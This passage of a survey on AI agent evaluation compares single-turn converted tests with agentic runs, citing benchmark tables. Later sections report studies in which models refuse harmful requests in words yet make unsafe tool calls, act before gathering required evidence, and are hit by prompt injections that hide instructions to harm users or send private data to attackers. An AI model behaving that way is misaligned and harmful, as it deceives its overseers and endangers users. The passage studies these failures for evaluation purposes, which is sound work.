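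These figures assume that a repair takes no extra time and that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Real agents have step limits, and a wrong click may lead to a screen where another error is more likely. If an agent's accuracy is 95 percent with a clean recorded history but 90 percent with its own untidy one, its success rate without repairs falls from 36 to 12 percent.

The task score of a next-action test follows the formula without repairs, because it requires every action to match. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* sampled many answers to each step of 419 recorded phone tasks, which averaged 8.2 steps. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open-weight model, produced a matching action for 87.8 percent of the steps, but matched every step in only 33.7 percent of the tasks. The formula gives about 34 percent. A model that matches most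 steps can thus have a low task score, which counts every mismatch as a failure whether or not it was a real error.

Yang and colleagues combine the two faults in a single inequality. If $J$ is the success rate in full runs of at most $H$ steps, then

$$J\ \ge\ 1-H\,C\,(1-M-\eta)$$

The term in brackets is the probability of an invalid action in a recorded situation. $C$ is the largest factor by which any situation is more common in the agent's own runs than in the recorded data, so it measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. For a five-step task with $M=0.80$, $\eta=0.15$ and $C=1$, the success rate is at least $1-5\times0.05$, or 75 percent. With $C=2$, this lower bound drops to 50 percent. With 20 steps, the bound is zero even if $C=1$.

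The inequality is more useful as an explanation than as a way to estimate $J$. An evaluator can measure $M$, but $\eta$ and $C$ depend on unlabelled actions and unrecorded situations. The proof also assumes that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the data, but one wrong click can lead to a screen that no demonstrator opened.

Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by allowing mistakes in their recordings. Earlier projects had required every step to be correct, but a model that sees only perfect runs has little opportunity to learn how to recover from errors. Wang and colleagues used the recordings mainly for training, but a test prompt could also show a history with a wrong click in it and ask for the next action. That would test whether a model can repair an error, though not one it made itself.

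### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

The two faults can raise or lower a converted score. The clearest evidence comes from Mind2Web tasks, on which Zheng and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. The agent's success rate was 12 percent offline, on stored pages, and 36 percent on live websites. They attribute the gap to tasks often having several workable plans. The offline task score also makes no allowance for exploring a page or correcting a mistake.

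The step scores from the same study erred in the other direction. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on Mind2Web recordings, got between 39 and 54 percent of the steps right on the three test sets, but it completed only 8.9 percent of the tasks on live websites. An evaluator could easily mistake the 54 percent step score for a task success rate and greatly overestimate how often the model completes live tasks.

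GPT-4V did far better when people located the button or field it had described. With this help, it matched 62 to 65 percent of the recorded steps and completed 51.1 percent of the tasks on live websites. If every mismatch had made the task fail, an agent with a step score of 62 percent would complete a seven-step task only about 4 percent of the time. Many of GPT-4V's mismatches must therefore have been valid alternatives or errors it later recovered from.

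The comparison is limited because Zheng and colleagues left out tasks that required a login and watched the agents to stop them from placing orders or changing user profiles. Live websites also change, so an agent may see a different page from the one in the recording. These differences could raise or lower the online score, but they are unlikely to explain why GPT-4V with human help had such a large lead over FLAN-T5-XL in full runs when its lead in step score was only 8.4 points on new tasks from familiar websites.

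Whole-task scores, like step scores, can be higher in the converted format than in the agentic one. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), GPT-4o solved 77.5 percent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan and at most 40.0 percent when it acted step by step.

### Whether the test ranks agents correctly

A biased score can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. Yang and colleagues tested many models on AndroidControl and on AndroidWorld, where agents carry out tasks in real apps on a simulated phone and the benchmark checks the phone's final state. The table gives the percentage of recorded actions matched on AndroidControl, with high-level instructions, and the percentage of tasks completed within 20 steps on AndroidWorld. In both tests, the two OpenAI models used a separate program to find the screen position of the element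 they had chosen.

| Model | Actions matched, AndroidControl | Tasks completed, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 48.7 |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5 | 7.8 |

The same models rank first and last on both tests. But small differences in actions matched are a poor guide to differences in tasks completed. GUI-Libra-3B is a small model that Yang and colleagues trained on recordings, including some from AndroidControl. It matched slightly more actions than GPT-4o but completed far fewer tasks. The two smaller Qwen models are 2.5 points apart in actions matched and almost 22 points apart in tasks completed.

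The results for GUI-Libra-3B and FLAN-T5-XL suggest that a next-action test overstates the ability of models trained on recordings. Such models were trained to do what the demonstrators did, and the test scores them on that. Two cases don't establish a general rule, and GUI-Libra-3B also improved greatly in full runs, from the 3.5 percent of AndroidWorld tasks it completed before this training.

The next-action score works better for following one model through training. Yang and colleagues saved versions of their 3B and 7B models at different points in training and measured each on both benchmarks. The linear correlation between the two scores was 0.76 across all the saved versions. Some versions were trained with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's behaviour at the start of this stage, when it had already learned from the recordings. The correlation was 0.89 for these versions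 and 0.63 for those trained without the penalty. This fits their inequality, because the penalty limits both how much probability shifts to unrecorded actions and how far the agent strays from recorded situations.

A next-action test can therefore give a developer some evidence of whether further training is helping, at least with this method. The correlations come from only two model sizes with closely related training, so they don't show how well the test would compare unrelated models.

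### Reasoning looks less useful than it is

Next-action tests can also mislead developers about a design choice. Yang and colleagues trained and ran their 3B model with and without written reasoning before each action. Leaving out the reasoning raised its Mind2Web step score slightly, from 42.7 to 43.4 percent, but cut its AndroidWorld success rate from 25.2 to 12.2 percent. Its AndroidControl score fell from 55.8 to 48.7 percent, so that test did reveal some of the loss.

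*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* contains similar results. Several models matched more recorded actions with reasoning turned off. On GUI Odyssey, a set of long phone tasks, MiMo-VL-7B-SFT's match rate rose from 56.6 to 70.3 percent.

To find an explanation, the researchers had models answer the same prompts hundreds of times. Answers varied more with reasoning. Reasoning helped on steps a model usually got wrong, but made it less consistent on steps it usually got right. Overall, reasoning lowered the score when the model had one attempt per step, but raised it when the model had eight attempts and needed only one match.

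More variety hurts when only one action counts as correct, but it may help in a real run, where other actions can also work and a failed action gives the agent information. Reasoning may also help an agent notice when something has gone wrong, which a recording of a successful run never requires. Neither study separates these two effects. An evaluator who uses next-action scores to decide whether an agent should reason could easily make the wrong choice.

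### Semi-online evaluation

In a normal next-action test, even if a model matches every recorded action, the history it gets leaves out the thoughts it had when choosing those actions. In the refund task, the model may have noted after the first step that `ch_81` and `ch_82` are the duplicates and that it can ignore `ch_90`. The fourth prompt doesn't include that note, so the model has to work this out again.

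Semi-online evaluation puts the model's own outputs back into the history. At each step, the evaluator compares the model's action $\hat a_t$ with the recorded action $a_t$ and stores one of two entries:

$$e_t=\begin{cases}(o_t,\hat a_t,\hat r_t) & \text{if }\hat a_t=a_t\\(o_t,a_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $o_t$ is the recorded observation and $\hat r_t$ is the model's reasoning. The next prompt contains all the entries so far. If the model matches the first two refund actions and then checks the wrong charge, its fourth prompt contains its reasoning from the first two steps and the recorded action for the third. The evaluator has to give the model the prompts in order, because each depends on the previous answers, but still doesn't need an environment.

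The method corrects the mismatch between the history in the prompt and the one the model would have written itself. The effect on most scores was small. Across eight models, the average share of matched actions rose by 0.05 to 3.7 percentage points. In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the history came from the model itself, using GUI-Owl-7B, a model built for operating phones. The model did better when the history contained more of its own successful steps, especially recent ones. The benefit was greatest on steps where the model was unreliable. Its own notes sometimes made it do slightly worse on steps it already got right.

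Semi-online evaluation still has both main faults. It counts a valid action as an error if the action differs from the recording. After any mismatch, the evaluator replaces the model's action with the recorded one, so the model still doesn't have to continue from the state its mistake would have produced.

To see which method better predicts full runs, the researchers compared scores from both with six models' success rates on AndroidWorld. The table gives percentages, and its first two columns show the average share of matched actions on five sets of recorded phone tasks.

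| Model | Recorded history | Semi-online history | Tasks completed, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 55.9 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 62.8 | 47.6 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 71.7 | 67.0 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1 | 76.2 | 65.9 |

The step score accounted for 48 percent of the variation in AndroidWorld success with recorded histories ($R^2=0.48$) and 62 percent with semi-online histories. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.66 with recorded histories and 0.77 with semi-online histories.

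In the first two rows, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored about two points higher than Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking with recorded histories, but Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking completed four times as many AndroidWorld tasks. Semi-online evaluation ranks the two models in the same order as AndroidWorld, but it separates them by less than two points, while their AndroidWorld success rates differ by 39 points.

The improvement in correlation also depends heavily on one model. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same published figures give an $R^2$ of 0.67 for recorded histories and 0.65 for semi-online ones, so the advantage disappears. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and neither method reaches that. Semi-online evaluation is a sensible idea, but these data are too few to show that it predicts full runs better. The researchers describe it as an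 approximation and not a substitute for online testing.

Differences in tasks and harnesses, rather than the next-action format, may explain some of the disagreement between the columns. The five sets of recordings cover tasks other than those in AndroidWorld, and two of them use Chinese apps. The online scores also depend on the harness. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct completed 47.6 percent of the AndroidWorld tasks here but only 30.4 percent in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the agent had no extra modules and had to declare explicitly that it was finished. When they added a module that summarised each step, the score rose to 39.1 percent. A matched comparison would cut recordings of successful AndroidWorld runs into prompts and test the same models on those prompts and in the live apps with one fixed harness.

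## Asking what should be done instead of having the model do it

A next-action test asks for an action, even though nobody carries it out. In the fifth conversion, the model only judges an action that the evaluator proposes, or describes what should happen. For the refund, the evaluator could collect the records and write this prompt:

> Account C-204 shows two charges of 48.00 dollars on 3 March, `ch_81` and `ch_82`, but the customer placed only one order. Duplicate charges qualify for a full refund within 30 days, once the payment has settled. `ch_82` settled on 5 March. May the shop refund 48.00 dollars for `ch_82`?

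The model answers yes, no, or that it needs more information, and a program compares the reply with a stored answer. The evaluator can instead leave out the proposed refund and ask what the shop should do about the complaint. The reply is then a description, which a person or a language model has to compare with a reference answer.

As with state in context, the evaluator has already found the relevant records. The prompt also supplies the charge and the amount, and it mentions permission, which an agent would have to think to check on its own. A model can also answer correctly without understanding the case. For example, if every refund proposed in a test is valid, a model that always answers yes gets a perfect score.

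### Judging an action and carrying it out

*From Evidence to Action* introduced SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases from six areas of work, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. In 86 of the cases, the model judges a fixed action. The other 570 run in simulated environments, where the model must investigate and then either act or correctly hold back.

In the interactive cases, a program checks whether the agent took the right action and whether it had first obtained the necessary evidence. An agent that refunds `ch_82` after looking up only `ch_81` fails, even if the refund was due and the amount was correct.

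The researchers tested ten pairings of a model with a harness. The pairings scored between 77.9 and 97.7 percent on the judgement cases, but only between 31.3 and 61.1 percent on the interactive cases that required a single action. The two sets contain different cases, so the researchers also rewrote 100 of the single-action cases as judgements, with a proposed action and all the evidence in the prompt. The table gives the success rate in each format. Inspect is a general-purpose harness, and ZCode is the harness associated with the GLM models.

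| Model and harness | Judging the action | Original interactive task | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 95 | 52 | 43 (32 to 54) |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 97 | 28 | 69 (59 to 78) |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99 | 33 | 66 (56 to 75) |

The judgement scores are within four points of each other, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded far more often than GLM-5.2 when it had to do the task. An evaluator who saw only the first column would have no reason to prefer DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

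All 100 proposed actions were valid, so a model could have scored 100 percent by approving everything. To check for this, the researchers added 24 actions with a wrong argument, and all three pairings rejected every one. The models were therefore not approving actions blindly, although the check doesn't cover cases where the evidence is incomplete.

The comparison changes at least three things at once. In the interactive format, the model has to find the evidence, build the action with the right tool, target and arguments, and meet a stricter standard, because a correct action taken too early counts as a failure. A grader that checked only the final state of the environment might have passed some of these runs, so the gap would probably be smaller on a benchmark scored that way. The grading program seems to apply the stricter standard accurately. Human reviewers examined 300 actions from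 the runs and disagreed with the program on only five about whether the evidence supported the action.

### Supplying the action in both formats

A second experiment reduced the difference between the formats by giving the model a proposed action in both. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 33 tasks, for 99 scenarios in total. In the first version, the action is valid and the model should allow it. In the second, one argument is wrong and the model should block the action. In the third, a decisive record is missing and the model should defer until it has more information. A model that always answers "allow" scores 33.3 percent.

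The three formats in the two experiments divide the work as follows.

| Part of the task | Judgement with records | Judgement without records | Original interactive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence | Evaluator | Model | Model |
| Choosing the action and its arguments | Evaluator | Evaluator | Model |
| Deciding whether to go ahead | Model | Model | Model |

The first experiment compared the first and last columns, and the second compared the first two. The percentages of correct decisions were much closer together in the second experiment.

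| Model and harness | Records supplied | Records looked up | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 100.0 | 94.9 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 94.9 | 72.7 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 99.0 | 93.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 97.0 | 90.9 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 93.1 | 85.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 90.1 | 79.0 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 94.9 | 81.8 | 13.1 |
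| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 73.7 | 83.8 | −10.1 |

Technical failures reduced the DeepSeek comparisons to 87 and 81 scenarios. They also left too few scenarios to compare the formats for a fifth model, Qwen3.8-Flash.

GLM-5.2 in Inspect did better when it had to look up the records, probably because it gave only one invalid reply that way, compared with 23 when the prompt supplied them. Each invalid reply counted as wrong. Among valid replies, it was right 96 percent of the time with the records supplied and 85 percent without them, so the reversal disappears. Invalid replies probably also explain most of the largest gap, which was for Claude Opus 5 in Inspect. It gave 5 invalid replies with the records supplied and 24 without them, and the gap shrinks from 22 to 4 points when only valid replies are counted. These recalculated figures are rough, because a model may be more likely to give an invalid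 reply when a scenario is hard, but they suggest that evaluators should report invalid replies separately in both formats.

For GLM-5.2 in ZCode, the gap was 66 points in the first experiment and 13 in the second, which shows how much it depends on what the evaluator supplies. In a static judgement, the evaluator can give the model only the records or add a finished action, and the interactive version can leave the model all of the work or only part of it. The difference between the two gaps doesn't measure how much having to build the action lowers the score, because the cases differ and the second experiment scored only the decision, not the investigation behind it.

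### Stopping early and acting too soon

In some of SafeActBench's interactive tasks, the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7 to 62.9 percent of runs on these tasks, depending on the model and harness. In the single-action tasks, agents acted before they had all the required evidence in 37.0 to 66.9 percent of the runs in which they tried to act.

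When agents gathered all the evidence before acting, they usually succeeded. Nine of the ten pairings completed between 93.2 and 100 percent of such runs, and the tenth completed 83.3 percent. These may have been easier cases, since an agent is more likely to find everything when there is less to find. Still, the figures are consistent with the high judgement scores. Most of the difficulty was in finding the evidence, which the converted prompt supplies.

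An agent can also fail after a complete investigation. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit a bibliography. It read a record with the identifier `cites_filtered_v3` but then submitted `cset_filtered_61`, and the system didn't carry out the action. A judgement prompt would have included the identifier in the proposed action, so the model could not have made this mistake.

If missing evidence is the main problem, collecting it automatically should help. The researchers tested this on tasks with several dependent actions, using software that queried the information tools, organised the results and checked the form of the agent's plan. The success rate of GLM-5.2 in ZCode rose from 12.1 to 58.0 percent on fixed-order workflows and from 34.1 to 68.0 percent on branching workflows. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code hardly changed, going from 60.6 to 60.4 percent on fixed-order workflows and from 65.9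 to 66.3 percent on branching ones. Supplying the evidence therefore seems to help most when an agent is poor at finding it.

Agents also ignored gaps in the evidence after encountering them. In 43 single-action cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, so no agent could justify the action. The three pairings tested still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had queried the tool that normally returns the record. When the researchers gave the agents the relevant tool responses directly, with the record still missing, the agents acted in 30 to 42 percent of cases.

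The same models rarely overlooked a missing record when they only had to judge an action. GLM-5.2 in ZCode made five errors on the 99 scenarios with the records supplied, so it must have deferred correctly in at least 28 of the 33 scenarios where a record was missing. The cases differ, but the contrast suggests that the form of the question matters. Unlike an instruction to issue the refund, a prompt that asks whether an action is permitted and offers "defer" as an answer directs the model to look for missing information.

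### Answering one question about a task that takes many steps

In *InteractiveWorld*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared the formats on tasks for an assistant in smart glasses. The assistant sees what the wearer sees and gives instructions in ordinary language, while the wearer does the physical work. In the interactive version, a second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the wearer and controls a body in a simulated building. A task counts as passed only if every required object ends up in the right state, such as the pizza in the oven and the fridge closed.

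In the static version of the same 120 tasks, the recorded view stopped just before the assistant had to respond, and each model answered a single question about it. An automated judge accepted any answer with the right fact, instruction or plan, whatever the wording. The table shows how the question varied with the type of task. Each score is the average percentage of tasks passed by the eight models that took both versions. There were 20 tasks of each type.

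| Type of task | What the static question asks for | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance through a procedure | The next useful instruction | 43.8 | 12.5 |
| Planning | The full plan | 48.1 | 18.8 |
| Accessibility, for a blind user | The next useful instruction | 52.5 | 31.3 |
| Decision | The answer or choice | 65.0 | 60.6 |
| Preventing a mistake | Whether to stop the person, and why | 67.5 | 28.1 |
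| Finding an object | Where the object is | 46.9 | 26.3 |

Overall, the models passed 54.0 percent of the static tasks and 29.6 percent of the interactive ones. All eight did better in the static version, by 11 to 31 points.

The conversion made little difference to the decision tasks. In one, the assistant works out the cost of a milk order from a price sheet, and once it has the right answer, it has little left to explain to the person. A guidance task, by contrast, can require instructions for putting away 14 bottles of chemicals and clearing up broken glass. The static version requires only one instruction, so the model can pass without keeping track of what the person has already done. Success in the interactive version also fell as tasks got longer, and was about 43 points lower on the longest tasks of each type than on the shortest, although long tasks may be harder for other reasons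 as well.

The tasks about preventing mistakes had the widest gap, with GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropping from 75 percent in the static version to 15 percent in the interactive one. In one example, a person says the dough is ready and will go straight into the oven, and the assistant should point out that it first needs an X cut into the top. The static version stops the recording at this moment and asks whether the assistant should interrupt. In the interactive version nobody asks, so the assistant has to watch a person who is mostly doing things correctly, stay silent, and notice the mistake in time. The timing of the static version's question reveals that the moment matters, which is another form of oracle leakage.

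The models ranked similarly in the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in both. Claude Opus 5 came second in the interactive version, where the person had to follow the advice, with 33.3 percent, but fifth in the static one with 54.2 percent. These differences amount to a few tasks each, and every model took each static question only once, so the order in the middle of the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

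Wang and colleagues found many tasks that models passed only in the static version and many that they passed only in the interactive one. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 17 of the 20 decision tasks interactively but only 14 statically, so it must have passed at least three only in the interactive version. Across the other five task types, its scores mean that it passed at least 27 tasks only in the static version.

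A model could fail the static question but pass the same task interactively for several reasons. During a run, models asked the person to look around the room or turn over a package to show the label, so they could get information missing from the recording. They could also correct a bad instruction after seeing its result. Some of the static failures resulted from the conversion, because a question without enough evidence to answer it counted as a failure for every model.

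The simulated person doesn't seem to explain the gap. On 36 of the tasks, three real people played that role in the simulator instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 42.6 percent on average with the real people and 36.1 percent with Gemini. The scores of the other three assistants changed by less than three points.

### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

Safety tests often make this conversion implicitly. An evaluator sends a harmful request in chat and checks whether the model refuses. If the model will work as an agent, the test uses its refusal in words as a proxy for a decision not to act.

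Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with matched requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each request to five open-weight models in chat, with tools available, and with tools plus extra pressure to comply. For each tool, they wrote rules that mark certain calls as unsafe, such as a call that requests protected data or leaves out a required approval. The table gives percentages for 384 harmful requests per model, without the extra pressure. The last column is calculated from the published figures in the other three.

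| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 14 |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe tool calls. When it had tools, Qwen made an unsafe call on more than half of the requests it refused in chat. Ranking the five models by chat refusals would put Qwen second, although it was the least safe of them with tools.

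All five models were less likely to make an unsafe call for a request they had refused in chat than for one they had not. The difference was large for Llama-3.1-70B (23 percent versus 48 percent) but small for Command R 7B.

The results also include many changes in the safe direction. Command R failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests in chat, but made an unsafe call for only 11 percent of them with tools. However, whenever it called a tool for a harmful request, the call was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. A low rate of unsafe calls can therefore come partly from using tools less in general rather than from caution, so the evaluator should also report how often the model completes harmless tasks.

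The comparison changes the wording along with the format, because the tool prompts name the tools to use and the chat prompts don't mention any. A model might refuse the tool prompts less often because they look like routine office work. Gupta and colleagues also scored the tool calls a model wrote in one reply without running them, so the tool version is a single-turn test too. It can't show whether the model would have stopped after seeing a patient's record or gone on to do something worse.

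Explicit safety reminders reduced unsafe calls but did not eliminate them. Compared with a neutral instruction, they lowered the share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma-3-27B and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B. The instructions that surround the tools are part of the harness, so this is a harness effect on safety.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had found a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when a model refuses. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weak pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 90 percent of the unsafe calls in Gemma-3-27B, almost always by stopping the model from calling any tool. In the other four models it prevented only 13 to 34 percent, so the weaker pattern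 is only part of the explanation.

### Refusals and tool calls in the same run

A model can also refuse in words and make the harmful tool call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six of the leading models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It happened in 219 runs even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. Most of their scenarios used prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary requests.

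Some of these runs were more harmful than others. In most test areas, any call to a tool that returns sensitive data counted as forbidden, and the refusal had to come in the final message, without any private details. Some agents may therefore have looked at the data and then declined to pass it on. That is still a failure if they had no right to look, but it is different from sending the data to a stranger.

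*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same pattern with plain harmful requests and open-weight models that could choose whether to use a search tool. When a model searched in response to a harmful request, it also refused in words in the same turn 33.6 percent of the time. An evaluator who read only the text would have recorded these cases as refusals.

The researchers then trained models on 80 written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, to test whether the training would carry over to tool use. It carried over unevenly: Llama-3.2-3B made fewer searches for harmful requests, but its search rate for harmless ones also fell, to 80.7 percent. They trained each model only once, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

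Refusals are a better guide when the evaluator measures them during the agentic run. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave models 110 openly malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, each needing two to eight simulated tools. It recorded how often models refused and how much of each harmful task they completed, with partial credit. Without any attempt to get around the safety training, the results for four models were as follows.

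| Model | Refused (%) | Harm score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22 | 62.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1 | 82.2 |

The models that refused more often did less harm. The harm score also reflects ability, since a model that accepts a task can still fail to finish it. These models are old, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the results suggest that refusals help predict behaviour when both occur in the same format. Even then, the evaluator has to read the whole trajectory, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that some agents refused only after running several tools.

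### Hidden instructions in fixed and live tests

An agent can also do harm when its user asks for something innocent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Evaluators test for this with both agent tasks and single-turn prompts.

*InjecAgent* (2024) uses fixed single-turn cases. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes two kinds of case in InjecAgent's set of 1,054. Some hidden instructions are meant to make the model use a tool that harms the user directly, and others are meant to make it collect private data and send it to the attacker.

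*AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases in a live environment. The tasks cover banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which used AgentDojo to test 13 models. Each test pairs a legitimate request with a hidden instruction. The agent works on the request with its tools, and a program checks the calls and the final state of the environment to see whether the attack succeeded.

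The two formats can produce different results for the same model. In a fixed test, the evaluator ensures that the model sees the hidden instruction. In a live run, the agent has to reach the message that contains it, and may then need several correct calls to carry it out. A weak agent can look secure in a live run because it never gets that far, even if it would obey the instruction in a fixed test. Conversely, a model might take the first harmful step in a fixed test but notice the problem in a live run when a later result looks wrong. Comparing the two benchmarks' published scores can't separate these effects, because the benchmarks use different tasks and attacks. An evaluator would have to cut AgentDojo runs at the point where the agent reads the hidden instruction, use them as fixed prompts, and compare the model's answers with what it did in the full runs.

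## Comparing a converted score with an agentic one

A reader comparing models may find a converted score for one and an agentic score for another, both in the same table and under the same benchmark's name. Let $C_m$ be the converted score of model $m$, $A_m$ its agentic score on the same tasks, and $g_m=C_m-A_m$ the gap between them. Then

$$C_1-A_2=(A_1-A_2)+g_1,\qquad C_1-C_2=(A_1-A_2)+(g_1-g_2)$$

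If a table compares model 1's converted score with model 2's agentic score, the difference between them includes the full amount by which conversion changes model 1's score. If both scores are converted, it includes only the difference between the changes to the two models' scores, which is zero when conversion changes both equally.

The matched SafeActBench comparison in *From Evidence to Action* shows how large the error can be when a converted score is compared with an agentic one. GLM-5.2's judgement score in Inspect was 97 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's interactive score was 52 percent. A table with those two scores would put GLM 45 points ahead, although GLM's interactive score was 24 points lower than DeepSeek's.

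### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from information that the evaluator supplies. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps agents that operate websites for a person wearing a camera. In one task, the person is making a snack and wants the agent to add the tortillas they are using to an online shopping cart. When the agents received the final requirements as text, six models completed an average of 86.1 percent of 200 tasks. When they had to work out the requirements from a recording and the person's own words, they averaged 64.2 percent. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 10 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 37. The agents used a browser in both cases, so these losses don't measure the effect of a single-turn conversion, but the difference between models shows that no single correction for supplied information would suit them all.

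The number of attempts also affects the score. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) ran each task four times. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, MiniMax M3 in the OpenCode harness succeeded in 62.8 percent of its attempts but solved 82.2 percent of the tasks at least once. If one score in a table is based on a single attempt and another on the best of several, the difference in attempts alone could produce a gap of almost 20 points.

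Time limits can have an even larger effect. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Switching from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task closed the gap. Spending more doesn't always help. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* by Liu and Han (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts at hard SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode. That difference could easily be chance, yet each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code. An evaluator should therefore report attempts, time and tokens for both formats.

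A model can also fail because its output has the wrong form. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model for operating screens, failed all 600 of its EgoUseBench runs. It named actions that didn't exist, pointed to invalid page elements and wrote malformed replies. Chen and colleagues note that this result applies to the interface all the models shared, and that they did not test UI-TARS with its own.

The form of an interface may affect models' scores even when they can use it. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered the same operations either as named tools with structured arguments or as text commands. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 out of 100 with the tools and 56.7 with the commands. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored higher with the tools, 64.4 to 59.5. Malformed output explains only part of these differences, because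 the interface also changed which actions the models chose.

A test can hide differences between models when their scores are near its maximum. On SafeActBench's separate set of judgement cases, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GLM-5.2 in ZCode both scored 97.7 percent, but they completed 60.3 and 32.1 percent of the interactive single-action tasks. Agentic benchmarks can have the same problem. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, contest scores separated the ten best agents, but all ten tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human. A small gap between formats may therefore mean only that both tests are too easy to separate the models.

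Finally, training can favour one format or harness. A model trained on recorded actions may do better on next-action tests than in live runs, as the results for GUI-Libra-3B suggested. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points in another. But a developer's own harness isn't always the best for its models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's harness and between 19 and 23 in three others.

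### Three claims a converted score might support

Whether these problems matter depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Level of agentic success | The model would complete 60 percent of refunds | The evaluator knows this model's gap |
| Ranking of models | Model A would complete more refunds than model B | The gaps are equal, or too similar to reverse the order |
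| One component skill | Given the records, the model recognises a duplicate charge | The prompt tests that skill and offers no easier route to the answer |

A claim about the level needs the most evidence. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, showed that cheap test items can predict agentic scores fairly well after calibration. They started with 19 non-agentic benchmarks of skills such as coding, reasoning and writing tool calls. For each of four agentic benchmarks, they selected about 100 items whose scores tracked success on that benchmark. They then fitted the equation

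$$\hat A_m=w^{\top}x_m$$

where $x_m$ lists model $m$'s scores on the selected items and $w$ contains a weight for each item. To test the method, they left out one of 14 models at a time, fitted the weights on the other 13, and predicted the missing agentic score. The average error was under 4 percentage points, and the method put about 85 percent of model pairs in the right order, where guessing would get half of them right.

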